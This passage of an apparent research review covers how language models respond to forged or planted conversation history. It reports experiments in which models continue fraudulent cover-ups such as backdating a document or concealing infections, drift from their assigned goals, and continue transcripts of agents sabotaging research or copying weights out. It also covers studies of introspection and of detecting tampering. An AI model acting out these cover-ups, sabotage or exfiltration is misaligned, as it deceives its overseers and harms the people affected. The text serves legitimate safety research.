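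In a scenario about a thesis, the record describes someone discarding inconvenient survey responses and renaming variables to make the filtering look planned. The adviser then asks for the raw data. After the neutral message, 16 of the 17 models hand it over, but with the added sentence, 13 choose a harmful option. Nine of those 13 pick the worst option, which is to backdate a document so that the exclusions seem planned from the start.

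Smaller models from the same two companies mostly resisted the added sentence, which raised the rate by 22 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 3 for GPT-5.4 nano. Small models are not always resistant, though. Gemini 3 Flash chose the harmful option nearly every time, and even Haiku did so in a scenario about concealing an outbreak of infections.

The benchmark also varied how many of the three past actions were harmful while keeping the sentence. When none were harmful, models chose harm less than 7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview switched to harmful choices after a single harmful action, while GPT-5.5 switched only when all three were harmful. Opus 4.7 levelled off at about 70% in this experiment, compared with 91% in the main one, so the exact figures seem to depend on details of the set-up.

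A harmless history can also lead a model to skip needed checks. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during routine coding chores. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 normally skipped a needed check in fewer than 1% of high-stakes tasks, but after reading the transcript of such a chore, they skipped it in 10% to 60%, depending on the model and the task.

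### Obedience, imitation or identity

The added sentence is an instruction in the system message, which developers train models to rank above everything else. The simplest explanation is therefore that the model obeys the instruction and uses the history only to work out which strategy to be consistent with. A second possibility is imitation, where three harmful actions make a fourth the most likely continuation. A third is that the model accepts the record as its own past and acts like the kind of agent that would have done those things.

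The neutral condition is the most helpful for distinguishing these explanations. It kept the same harmful history but left out the sentence, and the leading models ignored the history. For those models, neither imitation nor an accepted identity is enough without the sentence, although the sentence could still trigger one of them.

The other controls help less in telling the three explanations apart. Shuffling the order of the options made no difference, which rules out a preference for a particular position in the list. The harmless history shows that the sentence doesn't simply lower a model's standards, but all three explanations predict that result, since a model that obeys, imitates or identifies with a harmless record will behave harmlessly. All three also predict more harm as the number of harmful actions grows. The backdated document goes further than the earlier actions, but it is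 consistent with a strategy of making the filtering look planned, so it doesn't point to anything beyond obedience.

The effect of model size is also ambiguous. A larger model may be better at extending a pattern, which is the preferred explanation in the benchmark's documentation, or it may just be better at following an instruction that requires working out a strategy from three examples.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the more interesting case for imitation or identity as an explanation, because after a harmful history it chose harm 76% of the time even when nobody had asked for consistency. After a harmless history, it chose harm less than 7% of the time, but those runs included the request for consistency, which would itself have encouraged harmless choices. A harmless history with the neutral message would be a fairer comparison.

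The missing experiment would keep the sentence the same and change whose actions the model is reading about. The table gives the results that each explanation, taken alone, predicts for the leading models.

| Change to the test | Obedience | Imitation | Accepted identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence, keep the actions | Harm falls | Harm stays high | Harm stays high |
| Keep the sentence, credit the actions to someone else | Harm stays high | Harm stays high | Harm falls |
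| Keep the sentence, describe someone else's strategy without listing actions | Harm stays high | Harm falls | Harm falls |

The first row is the neutral condition, where harm fell to 0%. The other two rows would show whether the sentence works by triggering imitation or by activating an identity the model has accepted.

### The same harmful text under another label

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, came close to running the second row. They gave models eight pieces of harmful advice about money or extreme sports, then asked questions on unrelated subjects and counted seriously misaligned answers. The advice appeared either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of a tool. The last message either asked the model to continue in the same manner or didn't. The effect of the label is the difference between two differences:

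Γ = (assistant, asked − assistant, not asked) − (tool, asked − tool, not asked)

If Γ is zero, the request to continue works equally well whoever seems to have written the advice.

Without the request, neither model in this test gave misaligned answers more than 4.8% of the time. With the request, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate rose by roughly 45 percentage points whether the earlier advice appeared as its own replies or as tool output, and Γ was close to zero. Grok 4.1's rate reached 35.2% for financial advice and 19.0% for sports advice when the advice appeared as its own replies, but stayed below 2% when it appeared as tool output.

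Gemini doesn't have to accept an identity to produce its result. In a related test on the financial advice, the request raised Gemini's rate from 3.9% to 52.3% when the advice looked like a log of an assistant's answers, and from 0% to 68.0% when it looked like documents written by third parties. If Gemini had been trying to match its own past behavior, the log should have had the larger effect.

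Grok's result better fits the view that it treated the assistant's replies as its own, but it may instead have declined to copy the tool's advice because developers train models not to take direction from tool output. A cleaner test would keep the assistant label in both conditions and tell the model in one of them that another model wrote the replies. Kumaran and colleagues did this for a single past answer, and the model's tendency to stick with that answer disappeared.

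Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain their results. They also compared harmful advice presented as examples with the same advice presented as documents. Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was about 30 percentage points higher with the examples, even without an explicit request to continue, so imitation probably plays some part in that model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such effect. GPT-5.5 also chose harm almost every time in HistoryAnchor-100 once it had been told to be consistent, which again suggests that it needs an instruction. The two tests are only loosely comparable, because answering an unrelated question badly is a bigger step than continuing a course of action.

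### Taking over a run that has gone off course

Multiple-choice scenarios leave out much of what an agent does. HistoryAnchor-100 summarises the past actions in a few lines, offers the harmful options ready-made and records the model's choice without carrying it out. A real transcript would be longer and messier, and some models might notice that they hadn't written it.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a longer task, a simulation in which an agent manages a fund's investments. The system message sets one goal, such as maximising profit, while messages from stakeholders press for another, such as cutting emissions. They measured how far the agent had strayed:

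drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money opposing it) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in the others has a drift of 0.2.

Every model the researchers tested except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps when it started afresh. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift from the goal for 30 steps and had the other models take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, mostly drifted further. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

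Nobody told these models to be consistent with the record, so such an instruction can't explain the drift. But along with the transcript, they inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. In a version where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Their failure to sell could be simple inaction. Passing on the portfolio without the transcript, as Ganz and colleagues did with software files, would show how much the record itself contributes to the drift.

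A further experiment used each model's own history. The model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the original system message to make cutting emissions the goal. The edited history therefore showed the model disobeying its instructions for all 15 steps. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched.

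This is better evidence that a record can push a model to act against its instructions. It isn't conclusive, because the stakeholders now also pressed for profit in their messages, which favored the same choice as the history. Investing for profit is also hardly misconduct, and a model might resist more strongly if the record showed fraud.

The effect also varied with the task. In a hospital simulation where the goal was to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over a run that had strayed under pressure. Models that followed the system message over a conflicting user message didn't reliably resist inherited drift. Qwen3-235B, for example, was among the better models at following the system message but among the worst at resisting inherited drift.

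### Whether reasoning protects a model

HistoryAnchor-100 tested the GPT-5 and Anthropic models with reasoning switched off, which may matter a great deal. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a tedious but easy task. Each turn names a word, and the model looks up its number in a list and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at the hundredth turn.

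If errors were independent, a model that got each step right with probability p would finish t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time. In practice, the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories still made them less accurate.

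Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may push these models more toward getting the task right than toward continuing the text. The models' reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they may have solved each step from scratch. An agent in the middle of a project can't do that, because it has to build on its earlier work.

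On harder problems, however, a model can recognise an error in the record and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) showed models a wrong draft, then tested them on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The analysis kept only the cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons before answering, still did much worse than without one.

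Neither experiment involved misconduct or an instruction to be consistent. With reasoning on, a model might notice that the requested strategy is fraudulent and refuse, or it might get better at working out what the strategy requires. Running the same 100 scenarios with reasoning on would be an easy test.

### Repeating a mistake

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) compared errors planted in the assistant's earlier replies with errors suggested by the user. On problems about shapes, the average accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37% when the wrong answer appeared to be their own and by 39% when the user suggested it. The supposed author mattered more on controversial questions, where models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply and in 18% when it came from the user.

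Repeating a planted mistake lowered performance further. In three small open models, one planted mistake lowered average performance across six tests by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models also copied the specific mistake. On science questions with four options, about a third of wrong answers would match the planted one if the model erred at random. After two repetitions, 70% of Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers matched it, and after ten, 99% did.

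Imitation is the natural explanation here, since nobody had asked for consistency. A model might also treat several identical answers as evidence that the answer is right. This inference would be reasonable if the answers came from independent attempts, but repeating a transcript adds no evidence.

### Errors that nobody planted

A similar problem occurs in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for code that groups data with one method and later asks for a different method. The model carries over a setting from the first method, which introduces a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

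To find out how often this happens, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 review 729 of GPT-5.2's responses in 150 real conversations, and it judged that 14.3% had picked up something harmful from an earlier assistant reply. The most common problem was sticking to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. Other responses reused faulty code or repeated an invented fact.

Long contexts can make a model less accurate whatever they contain. The researchers therefore replaced the earlier replies in 96 of the flagged cases with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all 96. This shows that length alone didn't cause the problem. The result is less striking, though, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if the model had tried again with the original history. In one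 case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler, saying that something had gone wrong in its "earlier replies". It had taken the unrelated text as its own because of where it appeared.

### Leaving a model's answers out

If old replies spread errors, a program could stop sending them to the model. Huang and colleagues tried this with four models on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. They compared responses based on the full history with those based on less, and used GPT-5 to judge which response was better and which stayed closer to the subject. GPT-5's quality judgments matched a human's in 74 of 80 cases. The table shows how many models did about as well with less history as with the full history, or better.

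| What the model receives besides the new question | Quality | Keeping to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The latest exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries worked well partly because they kept the gist of a reply without the details that a model might copy, and partly because people often change the subject. About 36% of the later user messages could stand alone, so for those the model lost nothing by not seeing its earlier answers. Summaries also made the new responses about a quarter shorter.

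Dropping the replies altogether caused larger losses, mostly on follow-up messages that depend on something in the reply. If a user writes "the second one is not working", a model given only a placeholder can't identify what "the second one" refers to.

The study's title is slightly misleading, because the replies in the main comparison came from the models in the original conversations, not the models being tested. The researchers also ran a version in which each model received its own replies. In that version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without their replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them.

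The effect is easier to measure in mathematics, because answers are right or wrong. On 103 word problems that the user revealed piece by piece, models recovered part of their lost accuracy when their earlier replies were left out of the conversation history. In those replies, they had often guessed a detail before the user supplied it, then kept relying on the guess.

Since neither policy is best for every message, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to drop the replies. It kept over 99% of the full history's performance for 87% of the cost, a modest saving, and it only weakly predicted which version the judge would prefer.

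None of these conversations involved misconduct. If an agent has discarded survey responses and the adviser asks for the raw data, removing the record of the discarding might make the agent less likely to continue the cover-up, but the agent also wouldn't know it had anything to disclose.

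## What happens inside a model when its words are replaced

A planted word can disturb a model's predictions even when nothing in the reply shows it. Researchers measure the disturbance with two quantities. Surprisal is how unexpected a token was, given everything before it:

surprisal = −ln p(token)

Entropy is how uncertain the model is before the token arrives. It is the average surprisal of all the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

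entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model is about to name a drink and gives "tea" a probability of 90% and "coffee" 10%. The surprisal of "tea" is 0.11 and that of "coffee" is 2.30. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33. If the model gave each word 50%, the entropy would be 0.69. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm.

When software picks a model's words at random according to these probabilities, their average surprisal equals the entropy. Words from someone else tend to be more surprising, so surprisal is a possible clue to authorship. The clue is imperfect because the model in this example would itself produce "coffee" one time in ten.

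### Lower entropy on its own text

G. and Lindsey found that chat models have low entropy when they continue their own text. In the most striking example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats in its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. But chat answers differ from web pages in subject and format as well as authorship.

In an experiment to isolate the effect of authorship, five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then received all five sets of answers under the assistant label. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model had just written more predictable text, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. In a similar comparison of models of different sizes, the gap was a modest 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and close to zero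 for models with about 2 billion.

The base version of Llama, which has had no chat training, showed no such gap. To find when the gap appears, G. and Lindsey tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. Training on example answers produced the gap, but only under the assistant label. Under the user label, or with no label, OLMo was less certain about its own text than about other models' text. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then extended the gap to every format, and reinforcement learning widened it.

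The first two of these stages don't train a model on text it is currently producing, so a model can develop the effect without being trained on its own output. G. and Lindsey have no full explanation for the effect. They suggest that chat training may make a model more confident in assistant turns, and that the predictable words it then writes make it even more confident.

### How an unexpected word affects the next prediction

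This explanation depends on surprising words raising entropy and unsurprising ones lowering it. To check, G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, added a single token that the model considered likely or unlikely, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprisal, and ΔH is the change in entropy. The number a measures how strongly the model reacts to a token that is more surprising than expected. The number β is the proportional change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

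If a were 0.1 and β were −0.2 (both invented values), the model's own word in the example with two drinks, "tea", would lower the entropy by about 27%, making the model more certain about what follows. A single planted word, "coffee", would raise the entropy by about 41%, making the model less certain.

In the experiment, the strength of the reaction to surprising words (a) was similar for the chat model in a conversation, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The base model shows no sign of recognising its own text, so this reaction looks like a general response to unlikely text. Only β differed, and it was strongly negative only in conversations. Chat training adds this steady fall in entropy after ordinary words.

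The researchers also found patterns in the model's activations that track the surprisal of the latest token. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards low surprise reduced it. A separate pattern tracked entropy itself, but moving it across a range of 0.93 nats changed the real entropy by no more than about 0.06. As with the role probes, being able to read a signal from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

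### Choosing a topic before the first word

A chat model asked to think of a food may have settled on one before it writes anything. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended requests like this one. For every request, the chat model's answers clustered on fewer topics than the base model's.

The chat model then received an opening that didn't match its likely choice. After an open request to think of a food, its reply began with the opening of its own answer to a request to describe haggis. The rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same opening followed the haggis request, and this held for all eight subjects. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because an opening about haggis narrows down an otherwise open question.

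The chat model had written the opening itself, in answer to a different question, so an unfamiliar style can't explain this result. A model can therefore react to a prefill as unexpected even when the prefill is in its own style.

### Changing the question after the answer

Higher entropy is a change in the model's predictions, and the model's answer may not mention it. To study verbal reports, G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance someone had written the beginning of its answer (a prefill). They asked it to answer a question, look for signs of a prefill and state whether there was one.

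They then altered the model's internal version of the question and left the text alone. To do this, they replaced the intermediate results that the model had stored for one user message with those for another:

1. In one test, the model freely answered the open request about food and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers swapped in the stored results for the request about haggis. If the model had written about pizza, say, its answer no longer matched the stored question, and it now reported a prefill. The researchers tried the swap at several moments, and at least one worked in each of the eight subjects.
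2. In the other test, they prefilled the answer with text about haggis, and the model detected it. They then swapped in the stored results for the haggis request, so that question and answer matched. Across five subjects, the model had given the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. After the swap, this fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, as long as it came before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the question and answer when it judges them, rather than while it writes the answer.

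G. and Lindsey also split the swap's effect into the part that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy and the part that didn't. Only the second part changed the verdict, and it reproduced the full effect. A model's uncertainty after a planted opening and its report of a prefill therefore seem to come from different processes.

G. and Lindsey describe the stored results as the model's intention. A simpler reading is that the swap changes what the question appears to be. An answer about pizza to a question about haggis is suspicious whatever the model had planned to say. A better test would swap the results between two open requests that lead the model to choose different foods. Neither request would name a food, so a change in the verdict would point to the model's choice.

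### Inserting a concept before a planted word

Jack Lindsey had already run a related test on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked the model to read a sentence and name the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

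Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the concept of bread to the model's activations as it read the sentence, before it reached the planted word. Lindsey derived the pattern for bread by recording the model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracting the average for other words. With the concept added, models more often said that they had meant the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, showed the largest change of the nine released models tested.

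The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Inserting an unrelated concept had less effect than inserting the matching one, so the change wasn't just a reaction to a disturbance. Inserting the matching concept after the planted word, during the question about it, had no similar effect, so the models must have drawn on something they computed before the word appeared.

When a model accepted the word, it also invented a reason for having thought of it, much like the participants who explained choices they hadn't made. In one case, Opus 4.1 gave such an explanation for "bread" and then backed away from the explanation because the connection was so strange.

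Inserting the concept of bread probably makes "bread" a more likely answer, so a model that checks how likely the word was would accept it even with no memory of choosing it. Lindsey suggests a mechanism of this kind, in which the model compares its output with its earlier predictions. Accepting the word was a reasonable inference from evidence that Lindsey had falsified by inserting the concept.

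A different experiment in the same study has drawn more criticism. Lindsey inserted a concept into the model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At best, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post that repeats the experiment with 14 open models, reports that insertions also pushed the models towards answering "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, answers to the question about injected thoughts shifted no more than answers to the unrelated ones. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is, and then guess common words such as "apple".

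These criticisms matter less for the planted-word result, because the matching concept worked better than an unrelated one. If any disturbance made models say yes, both should have worked equally well.

### One word replaced throughout an answer

Those experiments mostly used a single model or model family. Cetoli's Sleight of Word benchmark tested 19 models, with 10,100 trials for each. Software replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word. Cetoli then compared the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement with the average for the same answer without replacements. Cetoli excluded the replacement itself, which would have been surprising by design.

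Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, which means the words after a replacement were typically 1.06 to 1.7 times less likely than the words of a normal answer. Entropy also rose in every model. The comparison is rough because it sets short stretches after a replacement against a whole undisturbed answer. A closer comparison would have the model continue from the same point with and without the replacement.

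A larger rise in surprisal didn't make a model more likely to comment on the odd word:

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Replies that remarked on the odd word |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.54 | 13% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.40 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.06 | 1% |

Remarking on a word is also easier than identifying the cause, so even the figure of under 0.1% for replies that mentioned a substitution may overstate how often models detected interference. In one of the replies counted, Qwen2.5-72B listed the days of the week with "hammock" in place of one of them. It called this a typo and said that "hammock" should be replaced with "Sunday", without noticing that someone had interfered.

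Other experiments have found the same gap between the information in a model's activations and the information in its answers, though they disturbed the activations rather than the words. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B processed them. Early in training, a probe could identify the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1%. By the end of base training, its answers were right 89.6% of the time. A probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, so a disturbance can be detectable in the activations without any self-knowledge.

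A model may fail to report tampering that it could report if researchers asked differently. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had inserted a concept, although its inner layers carried a clear signal of the insertion that faded in the last few layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Nobody encouraged Cetoli's models in this way or asked them about tampering, so their failure to report it doesn't prove that they couldn't.

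### Authorship or unlikely text

Cetoli's benchmark can't show whether the models were reacting to interference with their own words. An out-of-place word like "scarf" in the middle of a sentence makes the next words harder to predict, no matter who wrote the sentence. To separate the two effects, the benchmark would also need to put the same word in a user's message. If surprisal rose just as much there, the rise would not be evidence that authorship mattered.

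Models don't necessarily detect an odd word as a disturbance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replaced a word at one of ten positions without directly altering the model's activations. Models identified the correct position at most about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. However, their instructions were for a different task, and they might have done better if asked to find an odd word.

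*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides better evidence on what models respond to. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read short texts, mostly one-sentence news summaries, without the conversations that produced them, and judged whether it had written each one. The table shows the probability it assigned to having written the texts.

| Who wrote the text | Probability of "me" |
|---|---|
| The model, in its normal role | 85–88% |
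| The model, told to be a librarian | 89% |
| The model, told to be a pirate | 5% |
| The base version of the model | About as high as for its own text |
| A person | Close to 0 |
| Famous authors, in texts the model has memorised | Close to 0 |

The results are consistent with the model judging whether a text is something it would write in its normal role. It disowned summaries it had written as a pirate and claimed summaries written by the base model. It also disowned its own summaries when the software had picked words almost at random. Predictability alone doesn't explain its claims, because it did not claim famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it predicts with very low entropy. In most conversations, judging by role identifies the author correctly, but it fails when a model writes out of character or someone else writes in character.

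Even Llama's judgement of whether it wrote a summary is easy to shift. Pushing the activations along a pattern for low entropy made the model label about 99% of all the summaries as its own, including those written by people. Pushing them the other way made it label about 95% as not its own. In signal detection terms, the push moved the model's threshold without making it better at telling its own summaries from others. This is surprising because the patterns for surprise and entropy had no influence on its judgement about prefills. Recognising an isolated summary and checking an answer against its question may depend on different processes, so neither test should replace the other.

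Some evidence suggests that a model's activations contain more information about authorship than surprisal does. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared summaries by four small models with summaries by BBC journalists. When the news article was in the context, perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal, separated the two almost perfectly. Without the article, its AUROC fell to between 0.32 and 0.52, around chance or below it, while a classifier trained on the model's activations still scored at least 0.98.

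However, that classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples written by either the model or people, so it may have learned to recognise machine writing in general. A planted reply often comes from another model, and the experiment didn't test whether the classifier could tell two models' ordinary writing apart.

G. and Lindsey avoided the comparison with human writing by giving the same Llama model conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by Llama or by a small Qwen model. The patterns for surprise and entropy pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the two cases. If Llama were responding only to how surprising each word was, equally surprising words should have produced similar patterns. But Qwen's answers were probably also worse than Llama's, so quality could explain some of the difference.

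When Nguyen and colleagues removed the internal direction that models use to refuse requests, the recognition gap for harmful prefills fell almost to zero, which suggests that the models had mostly been reacting to the harmful content. Removing a random direction often narrowed the gap too, so refusal may not fully explain the gap.

In a more decisive experiment, researchers could sample many answers from a model and keep those that were about as surprising to it, per word, as another model's answers to the same questions. They could then put both sets under the assistant label. If entropy was still lower on the model's own answers, the model would be responding to something other than how unlikely the words were.

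Some planted text would trigger none of these signals. Suppose a model recommends tea nine times in ten and coffee otherwise. If a program replaces its tea answer with a coffee answer that the same model gave to the same question in another run, every word still comes from the model's own distribution. The coffee answer is a little unlikely, but no more so than if the model had generated it in this run.

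## Whether models recognise and report planted words

In three studies from June 2026, researchers asked models whether someone had tampered with their words, and the results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged up to 35% of planted text and never flagged its own. The ten open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested disowned about three quarters of the harmful answers that prefills had led them to give. But *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models did little better than guessing when asked whether their reasoning had been altered. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the planted text contained and how the researchers phrased their questions.

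### 1,527 harmless choices

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write thousands of questions, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs on a balcony, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. They tested each model only on the questions where its own preference was steady, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3. Eight models had enough steady preferences to be included. Because the questions differed between models, their scores aren't directly comparable.

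The researchers planted an argument for the option the model didn't prefer, either in its reasoning, in the opening words of its reply or in an earlier turn. After a forged turn, the user asked for one final answer. Outsiders can't write into the private reasoning of closed models, so for those models the researchers put the planted reasoning in the visible reply and marked it as thinking. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess which option each planted text favoured, and discarded any text it misread.

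After the model replied, they asked whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Where the text was planted | Flagged as not its own | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

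In 32% to 40% of trials, depending on where the planted text was, models either detected it without resisting it or resisted it without detecting it. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all eight models (r = 0.08). Claude flagged forged turns least often, perhaps because a complete reply has no point where someone else's words stop and Claude's begin.

Other models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of planted reasoning and 66% of planted openings, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of its own replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 hardly ever flagged anything.

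### What gives planted text away

The tested model had written the original version of the planted text itself. When another model reworded that text, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Claude Opus 4.5, sixfold for Sonnet 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5. Text that opposed a model's preference was also easier to detect than text that agreed with it, but this raised the odds less than twofold. For Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, detection depended on the opinion expressed and not at all on the style.

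Better imitation made planted text harder to detect. When the researchers gave the writer five samples of the model's ordinary answers to copy, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. In this test, its ability to spot planted text depended almost entirely on the text sounding slightly unlike its own.

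Some models flag planted text only when its style differs much more from their own. Wang and colleagues tested planted text rewritten in three styles: pirate speech, capital letters, and a cute internet dialect full of stutters and misspellings. Gemma 3 27B flagged 33% of the pirate text, 1% of the capitalised text and 96% of the dialect. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of the pirate or capitalised text and 7.5% of the dialect. The researchers conclude that models which seem unable to detect planted text just need a stronger contrast. Gemma's results fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek flagged very little of the text in any style.

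Claude's explanations don't reliably show what it noticed. When it could explain its verdict on planted reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mostly the visible thinking section. But an unaltered reply that the researchers published also has such a section, and Claude rarely flagged unaltered replies. It denied writing one planted opening that favoured chewy gummies because it can't taste anything, although another of its genuine answers praises how a ceramic mug feels in the hands. For forged turns, half of its explanations pointed to a contradiction between the earlier turn and its later answer. Claude could find that contradiction only because it had already returned to its own preference in the later answer.

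### Why models resist

Resistance depended mainly on whether the planted text opposed the model's preference. For Claude Opus 4.5, opposition multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while having another model reword the text made almost no difference. Part of this effect comes from how resistance is measured, because a model that ignored planted text and always gave its usual answer would be counted as resisting every text that opposed its preference and following every text that agreed with it.

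In a further test that avoids this problem, the researchers brought back questions on which Claude's preference was less steady and planted only opposing text. Claude resisted more often when its preference was steadier, but it detected planted text at about the same rate regardless. So a steady preference helps a model return to its usual answer but doesn't help it notice that someone else wrote the words. Discrepancy detection, the idea that people resist misinformation because they notice the mismatch, would predict that resistance and detection rise together.

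After a forged turn, 53% of the replies in which Claude resisted it gave the preferred answer without commenting on the change. When planted text interrupted Claude's own reply, Claude more often used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" before changing its answer.

The gap between resisting planted text and detecting it was widest on serious subjects. Wang and colleagues assembled 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as seeking power, and planted answers that Claude would normally reject. When they planted reasoning as well, Claude's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the text fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. In one case, a forged turn condemned waking a niece for school. Claude reversed the verdict and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree." When Claude resisted, it almost never said that someone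 else had written the words. It assumed that it had made a mistake, like the people in the park who found their moral opinions reversed.

### Asking more plainly and warning in advance

The figures of 9% to 35% are for answers given without reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 could think first, its balanced accuracy rose from 72% to 96% on planted reasoning and from near chance to about 70% on forged turns. Its score fell in every condition when it was asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of tampering.

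A warning in the system message also helped, raising detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. Claude still seldom flagged genuine text as planted, but it became more likely to abandon an earlier reply that really was its own. Its threshold for flagging text had been very high, and the warning may simply have lowered it.

### Transcripts of misconduct

Short questions about gardens and snacks are very different from the transcripts that safety researchers use. Wang and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 500 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights (the numbers that define it) to an outside machine. One model had written each transcript, and another had criticised it until it looked realistic. The researchers cut each transcript off before a harmful step near the end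 and had the tested model continue it. They then asked the model whether it had produced the earlier messages itself.

Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the misconduct transcripts, compared with 9% of forged turns about preferences. There was no matching set of genuine misconduct by Claude, so it is unknown how often the model would have disowned that too.

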